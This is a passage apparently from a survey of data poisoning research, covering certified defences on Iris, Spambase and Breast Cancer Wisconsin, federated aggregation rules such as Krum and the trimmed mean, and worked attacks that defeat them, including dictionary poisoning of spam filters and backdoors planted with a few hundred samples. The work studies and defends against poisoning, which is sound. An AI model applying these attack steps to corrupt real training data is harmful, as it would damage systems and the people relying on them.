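The easier test uses the first two species in the file, *setosa* and *versicolor*, whose petal lengths are at least 1.1 cm apart. At radius 0.3, the attacker can shift petal lengths by only about 0.4 cm. The longest *setosa* petal would then measure about 2.3 cm and the shortest *versicolor* petal about 2.6 cm, so a threshold of 2.45 cm would still separate them perfectly. The real worst case seems unlikely to be an accuracy of 40%, and much of the drop probably comes from the ranges being too wide. A radius of 0.3 is also small compared with ordinary mistakes in the data. The copying error in flower 38's sepal width is about one standard deviation, more than three times as large.

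MIBP-Cert is more stable than FullCert on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking half circles. At radius 0.01, Lorenz and colleagues certified 81.4% of predictions correctly on average with MIBP-Cert, compared with 71.5% for FullCert. MIBP-Cert's results varied by less than 0.1 points between training runs, while FullCert's varied by about 11. At radii of 0.001 and below, FullCert, the simpler method, did just as well.

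The same approach can also describe data errors that no attacker caused, which may be its most practical use. Lorenz and colleagues tried it on a health survey of 714 adults over 50, where the task is to predict how often someone visits a doctor. When they allowed the mental health ratings in the training data to be one step too optimistic, as self-assessments often are, 91.5% of the predictions could not change. When they allowed any value for the missing answers on mental health, the figure was 98.6%. These proofs show only that a prediction is stable, and the model was right just 56.3% of the time to begin with.

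### A whole training run as one problem

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, used an approach that Lorenz and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. They wrote the altered data, every update and the final test as a single optimization problem, so that no information is lost between updates. To make this feasible, they used a linear classifier instead of a network, and again only the first two species of Iris, with 80 flowers for training and 20 for testing. They trained for four passes over the data in batches of 20, which makes 16 updates. The attacker could replace up to eight flowers, 10% of the training set, with any measurements and labels within broad limits.

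The problem has a variable for each training flower that is 1 if the attacker replaces the flower and 0 if not. These variables can add up to at most eight. Other variables hold the false measurements and labels. Equations link these to the weights after each update, and the weights to the 20 predictions. The solver looks for the values that cause the most errors.

Any solution that satisfies the equations is a working attack, so the best one the solver has found so far gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage. The solver also calculates an upper bound by solving an easier version of the problem in which the yes-or-no variables can take values in between. It divides the problem into cases, such as those with and without flower 12 replaced, and drops any case whose upper bound is no higher than the damage from the best attack found. If the best attack causes six errors and the upper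 bound is nine, the true worst case is between six and nine. When the bounds meet, the solver has found the strongest possible attack and proved that none is stronger. If the hour allowed for each problem runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

Sosnin and colleagues used Iris to test ways of speeding this up. The upper bound depends on how narrowly the solver can limit each test flower's score in advance. Finding these limits separately would take two extra optimization problems for each of the 20 test flowers, so they introduced one imaginary flower that can take any position among the test flowers, which reduced the 40 problems to two. They also separated the possible replacements from the clean flowers, so that the wide limits needed for a false flower did not apply to all 80. Both changes tightened the upper bound but did little to find better attacks. To find those,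 they added a search that swaps a few poisoned and clean flowers at a time, retrains many models at once on a graphics processor and keeps any improvement. Together, the three methods substantially reduced the time to a full proof.

If an attacker can flip only labels, and no more than about four, the search alone can find the worst case by trying every combination. For 80 flowers, that means the 1.6 million cases counted above plus the smaller numbers for one to three flips. On an artificial set of 100 training points similar to Two Moons, the full method's solver proved the worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of altered examples. On a table of 320 diabetes patients, Sosnin and colleagues found the optimal attack on a linear model when the attacker could slightly change the recorded disease progression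 of 50 patients. The false values made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

The guarantee also depends on a fixed random seed, so the proof covers only one set of initial weights and one order of the training examples. An operator who shuffles the data and retrains needs a new proof. FullCert and MIBP-Cert have the same limitation, but Antidote mostly avoids it because training a decision tree involves no random order.

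### The cost of larger models

These methods have been limited to small models because they take so long to run. On Two Moons, MIBP-Cert took 19 seconds for each pass through 100 training points at the smallest radius, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. When Lorenz and colleagues increased the number of weights from 27 to 152, less than a sixfold increase, the time for one pass rose 37-fold, from 0.75 to 27.7 seconds. A small image classifier can have a million weights, which would mean two million optimization problems for every update. Larger attacks also make each problem harder. With batches of 100, the solver examined 116 cases in the first two updates at radius 0.01 and 174,552 at radius 0.1.

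Faster hardware would help only a little, since the number of cases can double with each additional yes-or-no variable. The alternative is to accept wider ranges. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which uses an improved form of interval arithmetic and usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The researchers applied it to retinal scans and to a model that steers a car, but in both cases they certified only the retraining of the last layers and assumed the earlier ones were clean. The method's ranges allow for the worst possible value of every weight at once, which no single attack could achieve, and they widen as the network gets larger or trains for longer. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than a developer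 would normally choose.

With these wider ranges, the older range-based methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all the 2026 paper's experiments, including those on Iris. One likely reason is that Abstract Gradient Training applies the attacker's budget to each batch. A budget of eight flowers then permits eight in every batch of 20, or 32 of the 80 training flowers. A certificate of 0% means only that the method could not rule out an attacker causing an error on every flower. On a problem this small, the exact method can show how far off such a bound is.

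That makes Iris useful for checking other methods, although an exact result on it is almost no evidence about the security of a real system. The percentages from different methods are not comparable, because each method assumes a different attacker. Antidote covers a few malicious examples that may already be in the data, MIBP-Cert covers small shifts in every example, and the exact method covers the replacement of a few examples. A developer who needs a certificate for a larger model today may do better to change the model than to analyse it. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with a voting defence on MNIST, against an attacker who flips labels. The voting defence did at least as well in every setting, although it used 3,000 separate models.

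## Spambase: word frequencies from 4,601 emails

Spambase is far too large for the exact proofs that researchers compute on Iris, but small enough for hundreds of ordinary training runs. Mark Hopkins, Erik Reeber, George Forman and Jaap Suermondt built it at Hewlett-Packard Labs in June and July 1999. *SPAM E-mail Database* (1999), their file accompanying the data, reports 1,813 spam emails (39.4%), 2,788 legitimate ones and no missing values.

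Spambase describes each email with 57 numbers and does not include its text. Each of the first 48 is the percentage of words in the email that match a particular word, such as "free", "money" or "meeting". The next six are percentages of characters that match a particular character, such as an exclamation mark or dollar sign. The last three are the average length of unbroken runs of capital letters, the length of the longest run, and the total number of capitals.

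Hopkins and colleagues report a typical error rate of about 7%, or some 320 emails, compared with 39.4% for a filter that lets everything through. They considered blocking a legitimate email much worse than missing a spam one. When they allowed no legitimate emails to be blocked, 20 to 25% of the spam got past the filter.

Part of this accuracy comes from whose mail was collected. The spam came from the postmaster and from people who had filed spam, while the legitimate emails came from filed work and personal mail. The word "george" and the area code "650" therefore indicate legitimate mail. The donor's first name is George, and his phone number in the documentation begins with 650-857. The UCI Machine Learning Repository also lists "857", "hp", "hpl", "lab" and "labs" as features. On average, "george" makes up 0.77% of the words in an email, three times the figure for "free".

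Such words help filter mail for one person or office but would be of little use for anyone else's. Hopkins and colleagues advise anyone building a general filter to hide these words or to collect legitimate mail from many more people. The bias also makes evasion look easy, since a spammer could add "George" to every message.

### The range of the features

Most emails have low values on most features, but a few have very high ones. The table is based on the documentation's statistics, and its last column shows how many standard deviations the maximum is above the mean.

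| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" (% of words) | 0.25 | 0.83 | 20 | 24 |
| "george" (% of words) | 0.77 | 3.37 | 33.3 | 10 |
| "!" (% of characters) | 0.27 | 0.82 | 32.5 | 39 |
| Longest run of capitals | 52 | 195 | 9,989 | 51 |
| Total capitals | 283 | 606 | 15,841 | 26 |

A common constraint set lets the attacker give each feature any value between the lowest and highest in the data. On Spambase, this allows extreme values, such as 15,841 capitals in one email. An attacker who adds 138 such emails, or 3%, raises the average number of capitals from 283 to 736. A similar attack would greatly shift the threshold of a filter that sets it from averages, like the one that counted exclamation marks.

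A linear classifier trained with the hinge loss has a similar weakness. If it gives each capital letter a weight of 0.001 toward "spam", an email with 15,841 capitals and the false label "legitimate" adds about 17 to the total loss, whereas an ordinary misclassified email typically adds between 1 and 2. Training can reduce the total loss by lowering that weight, even if the classifier then misses some real spam. The damage that distant points can do also depends on how well the two classes separate.

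Rescaling the features changes how much they count relative to each other, but it doesn't remove the outliers. The largest total of capital letters is still 26 standard deviations above the mean after dividing each feature by its standard deviation or scaling it to between 0 and 1. On the original scale, two emails that differ by 100 capitals are farther apart than two that differ by 20 percentage points in "free", so the capital counts dominate any method based on distances.

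Clipping, which replaces every value above a limit with the limit, restricts the attacker. With a limit three standard deviations above the mean, about 2,100 capitals, the same 138 emails could raise the average to 336 at most. The filter could then no longer distinguish an email with 3,000 capitals from one with 10,000, which is probably a small loss. Taking logarithms also helps, because 15,841 is 56 times the mean of 283, but its logarithm is only 1.7 times the logarithm of the mean. The attackers in two papers that both report a 3% attack on Spambase may therefore have had very different power if only one paper clipped the data.

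### How Krum selects an update

Spambase was also one of two datasets in the first experiments with Krum, a rule presented in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, NIPS 2017). Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and applies only the update with the lowest score.

Suppose a model has two parameters and seven clients, two of them Byzantine, so each score counts the three nearest neighbours. The five honest updates are (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 1). One attacker sends (55, 55) and the other sends (10, 10), which moves the mean of all seven updates to (10, 10), the same as the second attacker's update.

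| Update | Squared distances to all six others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5,998 | 3 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 5,879 each | 5 each |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 6,131 each | 5 each |
| (10, 10), Byzantine | 4,864 | 452 |
| (55, 55), Byzantine | 33,214 | 15,500 |

A server that counted all the distances would choose (10, 10), as the attackers planned. Krum chooses (1, 1), because the distant update no longer affects the scores of the honest ones.

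The attackers do better by staying close to the honest updates. If both send (2, 2), each has the other as a neighbour at distance zero and two honest neighbours at a squared distance of 1, for a score of 2. The lowest honest score is still 3, so Krum adopts the attackers' update. Krum limits how far attackers can pull the model but doesn't reliably exclude them.

The proof depends on that limit. In the example, each honest update has three neighbours and three non-neighbours. Only two clients are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour must be honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour. A Byzantine neighbour therefore can't add more to an honest update's score than that honest non-neighbour would. A Byzantine update is selected only if its score is no higher than that of every honest update, which keeps it within a distance that depends only on the honest updates.

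That distance can still be large. With 20 clients and six attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' condition requires the typical error of an honest update to be less than about a fourteenth of the length of the true gradient. Clients can reduce their error with a larger batch, but halving the error takes four times as many examples. Near the end of training, the gradient gets small and the guarantee stops applying.

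### The experiments on Spambase and MNIST

*Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020), describes training a neural network with two hidden layers on Spambase, using 20 clients and batches of three emails. A third of the clients were Byzantine and sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200. The model failed to learn when the aggregation rule was the mean, but with Krum it learned as if there had been no attack.

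A second kind of attacker knew all the training data, calculated an accurate gradient and sent its opposite, greatly scaled up. These attackers made up 45% of the clients on both Spambase and MNIST. With batches of at least 20 examples, Krum under attack was as accurate after 500 rounds as averaging without attackers. If this test also used 20 clients, nine were Byzantine, one more than the proof allows.

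Krum learned more slowly than the mean when there were no attackers, probably because it uses less data in each step. With batches of three emails, the mean of 20 updates uses 60 emails, while the single update Krum selects uses three. A variant called Multi-Krum recovers most of the lost information by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. With m set to n − f, it learned about as fast as the mean when there were no attackers. It also beat every other rule in the test when a third of the clients sent random numbers.

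Both kinds of attacker send updates far from the honest ones, so a rule based on distances should catch them. Krum's inventors describe the random attack as rather mild. The results confirm that Krum stops crude attacks that ruin the mean, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who stays close, like the pair at (2, 2).

Two of the three NIPS reviewers of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) objected that Spambase and MNIST are small enough for one computer, so nobody would need to distribute the training. One pointed out that 500 rounds is an early stage of training, and that setting m to n − f assumes the server knows the number of attackers. Another recommended rejection because Krum reduced accuracy when nobody attacked and helped only when a third of the clients were Byzantine. The experiments tested no smaller share, but a single Byzantine client can control the mean,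 so the second reason is weaker than it looks.

### The trimmed mean and later findings

The trimmed mean drops the b lowest and b highest values for each parameter separately, where b can be more than one but must be less than half the number of clients. *Phocas* (2018) proves that the rule also limits the effect of attackers who corrupt different clients' values for different parameters. In the example above, the seven values for the first parameter are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 10 and 55. With b = 2, the server averages 1, 1 and 2 and gets 1.33. The second parameter gives the same result, so the combined update is (1.33, 1.33), which no client sent. If both attackers send (2, 2) instead, the trimmed mean is still (1.33, 1.33), which is closer to the honest mean than Krum's choice.

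The protection weakens as the share of attackers grows. If the server knows the number of attackers, b, among n clients, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) bounds the squared error of the trimmed mean by 2b(n − b)/(n − 2b)² times a measure of how much honest updates vary. With 20 clients, this factor is 2.6 for six attackers and 49.5 for nine. Recruiting more clients doesn't make up for a constant share of attackers, according to a bound in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). One part of the error shrinks as clients join, but the part due to trimming a fixed share of them shrinks only when each client has more examples.

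*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) later identified a more serious problem with Krum in models with many parameters. Krum compares updates by distance, which cannot distinguish a small difference in every parameter from a huge difference in one. If honest updates differ by 0.01 on each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10, so an attacker can shift one parameter by about 10, a thousand times the usual difference, and stay within the normal distance. With 18 attackers among 39 clients, this reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained with Krum by 33%. The proof that training converges still holds, but the resulting model can be bad. A small network for 57 features has far fewer parameters, so an attacker cannot shift one of them as far, and tests on Spambase can easily miss the weakness.

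El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, which repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select n − 2f updates and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. Their attack had no effect on Bulyan, but the method requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be Byzantine. Other researchers have designed attacks to defeat Krum and tested some of them on Breast Cancer Wisconsin.

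Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how badly each can fail. It measures error as the squared distance between the server's result and the mean of the honest updates, divided by the average squared distance of those updates from their mean. The robustness coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach. For 20 clients, six of them attackers, the coefficient is between 1.8 and 10.2 for Krum and between 3.0 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum with m = n − f. An earlier upper bound for Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), is 10.5. Multi-Krum's upper bound is lower, but the ranges overlap, so the proofs don't yet show that it is safer in this case.

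### A certified defence against backdoors

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) also uses Spambase to test a certified defence against backdoors. The defence adds random noise to every training example, trains a model on the noisy data, repeats this many times and has the models vote. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, it can change only a limited share of the votes, so a large enough majority proves that the trigger made no difference. The trigger's size is measured as a Euclidean distance across all the altered examples together, so four rows that each change by 0.1 count as a change of 0.2.

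Training many neural networks is slow, but Weber and colleagues found a faster method for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an email the most common label among the k most similar training emails. The method calculates the share of votes exactly, without drawing any random noise. They tested it on Spambase with k = 3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and triggers of size 0.1. The table covers only test emails on which the backdoor fooled an undefended model, so that model's accuracy on them is 0%.

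| Trigger | Proven correct with RAB (%) | Correct with RAB (%) | Best of three other defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | 36.4 | 54.6 | 9.6 |
| Four-pixel | 33.3 | 50.0 | 9.6 |
| Blended into the whole example | 41.7 | 58.3 | 8.1 |

The trigger names come from images, so on Spambase a "pixel" presumably means a feature. RAB clearly did better than the other defences, but those detect traces of an attack in the layers of a neural network. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no layers, so Weber and colleagues had to give them the classifier's output instead. The same classifier did far worse on raw images, with a certified accuracy below 2% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

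The Spambase numbers need some caution. RAB's percentages may rest on only about a dozen emails, since they match 4 of 11, 4 of 12 and 5 of 12 for the proofs, and 6 of 11, 6 of 12 and 7 of 12 for the observed accuracy. However, the other defences' scores don't fit such small numbers. The undefended classifier was also right on 98.7% of clean emails, an error of 1.3%, compared with the 7% that Hopkins and colleagues considered typical. Such a low error is surprising for such a simple method, especially as Weber and colleagues say they used 1% of the training data, which would be fewer than 50 emails.

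The certificate also covers less than a full backdoor attack, in which the attacker usually adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels. RAB proves that the prediction would be the same without the trigger, but only with the false labels still in place. The trigger is also tiny, since a change of 0.1 in a word frequency on the original scale means one word in a thousand. Adding one word to a 200-word email changes that word's frequency by about 0.5.

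### Editing a row and writing an email

Attackers in Spambase experiments edit feature values directly instead of writing a message as a real spammer must, and many rows within the permitted ranges describe emails that can't exist. For example, a row could set the first ten words in the list to their maximum frequencies, which add up to 124% of the text. A row could also list a longest run of 9,989 capitals but only one capital in total. Editing an actual email also changes several features at once, since adding "george" slightly lowers the percentage of every other word in it.

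In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from a user's messages. They made it useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages. Mason (2008), in a SpamBayes mailing list post titled *interesting paper*, summarized the method as loading spam with huge dictionaries so that the filter blocks more legitimate mail after training on it.

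A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a user has 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, and the word "invoice" appears in two of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. The filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 20 emails that contain the whole dictionary, and the user correctly marks them as spam. "Invoice" now appears in about 2% of the spam and 0.2% of the legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as strong evidence of spam. The same happens to thousands of other uncommon words, and ordinary emails contain many of them.

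This is a clean-label attack, since anyone can send an email and the user supplies the label. Nelson and colleagues also showed that a more focused version can stop a victim from receiving a particular message. A company might, for example, fill spam with the words it expects in a competitor's bid.

Earlier tests suggested that extra words could damage a filter. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

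The dictionary attack would have little effect on Spambase. The dataset has columns for only 48 words, so "invoice" and nearly all the other words the attack relies on don't appear in it. An email that contained each of 10,000 words once would give each of the 48 a frequency of 0.01%, so the attacker's message would become a row of word frequencies close to zero. SpamBayes, by contrast, learns new words as they arrive.

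Real spammers also have more freedom than attackers in Spambase experiments usually do. A spammer can type 20,000 capital letters, for example, although no email in the collection has that many. A more realistic test would start with complete emails, calculate the features from them and have someone other than the attacker label the emails. Researchers would need another collection for that, because Spambase doesn't include the original emails.

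## Breast Cancer Wisconsin: cell measurements in two versions

Three datasets in the UCI archive share the name Breast Cancer Wisconsin. In two of them, the Original and the Diagnostic, the task is to predict whether a breast mass is benign or malignant from its cells. The third, the Prognostic, is for predicting how the disease will develop. The cases in the Original and the Diagnostic come from patients of William Wolberg, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin in Madison.

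The Original, the older version, has 699 cases, 458 benign and 241 malignant. Each case has grades from 1 to 10 for nine properties, such as the thickness of cell clumps and the uniformity of cell size. Wolberg reported his cases in eight batches between January 1989 and November 1991, and the file keeps them in that order. About 46% of the first 367 cases are malignant, but only 22% of the later 332. A researcher who trains on the top of the file and tests on the bottom would therefore have a different mix of patients in each. The maintainers removed two cases and changed several grades of 0, which the scale doesn't allow. Sixteen cases lack a grade for "bare nuclei", so papers that drop incomplete rows use 683.

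The Diagnostic dataset has 569 cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant. Its documentation, *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* by Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995), names two computer scientists, Nick Street and Olvi Mangasarian, as the dataset's other creators. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists Street twice, as "Nick Street" and "W. Street", so its recommended citation has four authors. Instead of grades, the table has computer measurements of the cell nuclei in a digital image of each needle sample. It gives the mean, standard error and "worst" (largest) values of ten properties, including radius, texture and area, for a total of 30 features. Many of these overlap, since radius, perimeter and area all measure size, and compactness is calculated from perimeter and area. An attacker who edits only the area column therefore creates a row that no real sample would produce.

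The Original and Diagnostic datasets are easy to confuse. The UCI Machine Learning Repository includes the Diagnostic file in the Original's download folder and lists it first. RDocumentation's *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Data from UCI website* describes the Diagnostic features but links to the Original. A copy of the OpenML entry for Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) Data Set (WDBC)* (1995) has the same wrong link. The Ljubljana cancer data that Holte used add to the confusion because UCI calls them just "Breast Cancer". *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) cites the Ljubljana dataset.

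A poisoning result is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say which version of the dataset it used. In the Original, every feature is a whole number from 1 to 10, so an attacker who respects the scale can't insert a case very far from the others. The Diagnostic measurements have no such scale, so an attacker can insert extreme outliers unless the researcher sets a limit. Bhardwaj and Sumangali (2025), in *A federated incremental blockchain framework with privacy preserving XAI optimization*, report an accuracy of 96.84% for a federated defence, but in the abstract they call the data only "breast cancer wisconsin".

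### Accuracy on 114 patients

Simple models do well on the Diagnostic data. Always guessing "benign" is right 62.7% of the time. Drews and colleagues trained decision trees that reached 91.2% accuracy with a single split and 94.7% at depth 4. The dataset's creators separated the classes with a plane using three of the features, which they chose by trying every combination of up to four.

A 20% test split of the Diagnostic data contains 114 patients, so one percentage point of accuracy is 1.14 patients, or 1.4 in the same split of the Original data. The gap between the two decision trees is four patients. At 97% accuracy, the margin from chance alone is about ±3 points, and an attack that adds two points of error adds about two misclassified patients.

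Scores on such small tables are also easy to inflate. In an experiment published in *Machine Learning* (2019), researchers duplicated every case in a Wisconsin dataset before splitting it at random. They put 80% of the rows in the training set, so about 80% of the test cases had an exact copy there. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 100% in 21 of 100 runs. Support vector machines, which rely less on memorizing individual cases, improved only slightly.

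### An attack that passes Krum and the trimmed mean

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the first systematic study of attacks on robust aggregation rules, used the Diagnostic data as one of its four datasets. The attacker in the study controls fewer than half of the clients and can rewrite their updates. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter of the model would rise or fall without an attack, then tries to move it as far as possible the other way. If s contains +1 for each parameter that would rise and −1 for each that would fall, the attacker maximizes s·(w − w′), where w is the combined model without the attack and w′ the model with it. The shift may be small in one round but adds up over many.

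Attackers can bias the trimmed mean even if the server discards all their false values. Suppose two of ten clients are attackers, and the eight honest updates to a parameter are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their mean is 0.5, so the parameter should rise. Both attackers send −4. The server drops the two lowest values, which are the false ones, and the two highest, 3 and 4. The remaining six have a mean of −0.5, so the parameter falls. Fang and colleagues conclude that sending values just beyond the honest extreme is the best attack of this kind, and they also use it against the median.

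Krum adopts a single client's update, so the attackers need it to select one of theirs. They move every parameter the same distance in the wrong direction, and all of them send nearly identical updates. With 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For a false update, 19 of these neighbours are the other attackers, at almost no distance, so only 59 distances add much to the sum, compared with usually 78 for an honest update. The false update can therefore be about 15% farther from its honest neighbours than an honest update would be and still be selected. To find a distance that works, the attackers start from a calculated upper limit and halve it until Krum selects their update.

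All this assumes that the attackers can see the honest updates, which is unlikely in practice. In a weaker version of the attack, they estimate the honest updates from what their own clients would have sent. On MNIST with the trimmed mean and 100 clients, the estimates gave the right direction for 76% of the parameters.

### Results on cell measurements and digits

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They trained a neural network for 2,000 rounds on each dataset, using 455 Diagnostic cases for training and 114 for testing. The table gives the test error in percent. "Flipped labels" means that the attackers corrupt only their own training data.

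| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack, partial knowledge | Attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Krum | 3 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| | Trimmed mean | 2 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| | Median | 3 | 4 | 17 | 18 |
| MNIST | Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| | Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

On the Diagnostic data, the attack raised the number of wrong diagnoses from about three in 114 to at least 16. Seeing the honest updates hardly helped the attackers on this data, but it clearly helped them against the trimmed mean on MNIST.

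Fang and colleagues suggest that errors may depend on the number of features, which is 30 for the Diagnostic data and 784 for MNIST. The number of classes probably matters too. Always guessing the most common class gives an error of 37% on the Diagnostic data and about 89% on MNIST, so the error has less room to rise on the cancer data. With partial knowledge, the attack on Krum raised the error by 82% of the gap between the clean error and the guessing error on MNIST, and by 41% of it on the Diagnostic data. Against the trimmed mean, the figures were only 10% on MNIST and 34% on the Diagnostic data. By this measure, the attacks did more damage on the cancer data under two of the three rules.

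Each client also held only four or five patients on average, compared with 600 MNIST digits. To make the split uneven, Fang and colleagues sorted the clients into one group per class and sent each example to the group for its class with a probability of 0.5. This produces a strongly non-i.i.d. split with ten digits, but with two classes it sends half of each class to each group, so the split is i.i.d. On MNIST, errors under attack generally rose as the split became more uneven, so the Diagnostic test may have understated the danger.

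An operator who watches only the training error might miss the attack, because that error still falls as usual. Fang and colleagues tried a defence, only on MNIST with a linear model, in which the server measures how each update affects the loss on 100 validation examples and drops the 20 most harmful updates. With the trimmed mean, this brought the error down from 23% to 12%, its level without the attack, but with Krum the error was still 58%. The defence would be awkward to use on the Diagnostic data, where 100 examples are nearly the whole test set.

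Later researchers have mostly used the attack as a baseline. Bhardwaj and Sumangali included it in their 2025 tests under a later name, STAT-OPT. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removed the need for attackers to coordinate. Each attacker pushes its own honest update in the opposite direction, and decides how far to push it based on how much the shared model changed between earlier rounds. On MNIST, with 20% of participants attacking, XFED reduced the accuracy of Multi-Krum by 12.5 points, compared with 11.9 for the older attack. Against the trimmed mean, the older attack reduced accuracy more, by 21.3 points compared with 15.2, but its attackers knew the aggregation rule and saw one another's updates.

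FLTrust, the most effective defence against XFED, limited the loss on MNIST to 7.4 points. The server trains on its own small trusted dataset and filters out updates that point in a different direction. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding any client data. A group of hospitals might agree to share a few hundred records with patients' consent, but none of the six datasets in the XFED tests is medical.

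### Poisoning other medical tables

In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) studied attackers who can only add false records. They designed a single procedure for attacking many kinds of model and tested it with six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. It generates records that either push predictions toward a chosen class or cause errors in general. The attacker needs only summary statistics, not the training data, and in some cases the attack works without even those, though less well. Such statistics are often easy to get because medical papers tend to print the average measurements of sick and healthy patients. An attacker could use them to invent a record with typical malignant values and label it "benign".

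Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues propose detecting such attacks by tracking several measures of accuracy and looking for unusual changes. The Diagnostic dataset is so small that one misclassified patient lowers test accuracy by 0.9 points, so this method would probably catch only large attacks on it.

The choice of model can matter as much as the attack. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) altered the "vital status" of patients in up to 30% of the training data. At 30%, a random forest lost 2.15% of its accuracy and logistic regression, a linear model, lost 28.21%. Even the larger loss is smaller than the share of poisoned data, so it falls short of Suya and colleagues' standard for an effective attack. A neural network narrowly met the standard, losing 10.28% when the attacker altered 10% of the data.

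*Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models* (Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) uses the Diagnostic data to illustrate 17 types of poisoning. Some of the examples don't fit the data. One targets older patients, but the table has no ages. Another generates synthetic images of tumours, but the table contains only measurements.

Medical poisoning research has since turned to language models and medical images. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites evidence that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can plant a backdoor regardless of dataset size. In its hypothetical case, an insider adds 250 images to a million, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. In the Diagnostic dataset, 250 examples would be more than half of the 455 training cases, so experiments on it can't test an attack that places a few hundred poisoned examples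 among a vast number of clean ones.

### One surgeon's patients and a group of hospitals

Dividing the Diagnostic data among clients doesn't recreate a group of hospitals, which Fang and colleagues mention as possible users of federated learning. All the patients come from one surgeon's practice, and the same team measured all the samples. Real hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and especially size.

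*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each split by the four to six hospitals or regions its data came from. Several rules don't work with so few clients. To tolerate one attacker, Krum needs at least five clients and Bulyan seven, so a group of four hospitals can use neither.

Unequal amounts of data cause another problem. In a collection of skin images, one centre holds 53.4% of the training data. If the server weights the median by the number of images, that centre's update always becomes the result, whatever the other five send. When that centre turned malicious and sent false updates, the weighted median's score fell by 25.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the unweighted median.

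Malkani also retrained without the attacking hospital to separate the harm done by its false updates from the loss of its honest data. In a heart disease dataset, the Cleveland hospital holds 41% of the training data. Accuracy with the median fell by 18.8 points when Cleveland attacked and by 19.1 points when it was left out, so the false updates did no additional harm on average. Dividing the Diagnostic data evenly among 100 clients can't show this effect, because the 80 honest clients still have plenty of similar patients.

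The Wisconsin data are useful mainly because they contain real diagnoses, anyone can download them, and they are small enough for certified methods such as MIBP-Cert. Without such data, researchers who lack access to hospital records may have to invent their own. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, used 12,000 synthetic records for this reason and left tests on real ones for later. The age of the Wisconsin data also matters little when testing whether an attack can get past an aggregation rule, because a rule that fails on an easy dataset has a weakness however old the samples are.

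The heart disease data in Malkani's tests are a better choice for claims about hospitals because they keep the four hospitals separate. They are nearly as small, with 740 patients.

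## MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits

MNIST is at least 100 times as large as either Wisconsin table, and anyone can see what an attacker changed by looking at the altered digit. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges built it in 1994 from two NIST collections. NIST meant the first, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the second, written by 500 high-school students, for testing. The students' digits were much harder to classify, so a high test error might have come from a bad model or just from the lack of students' handwriting in the training data.

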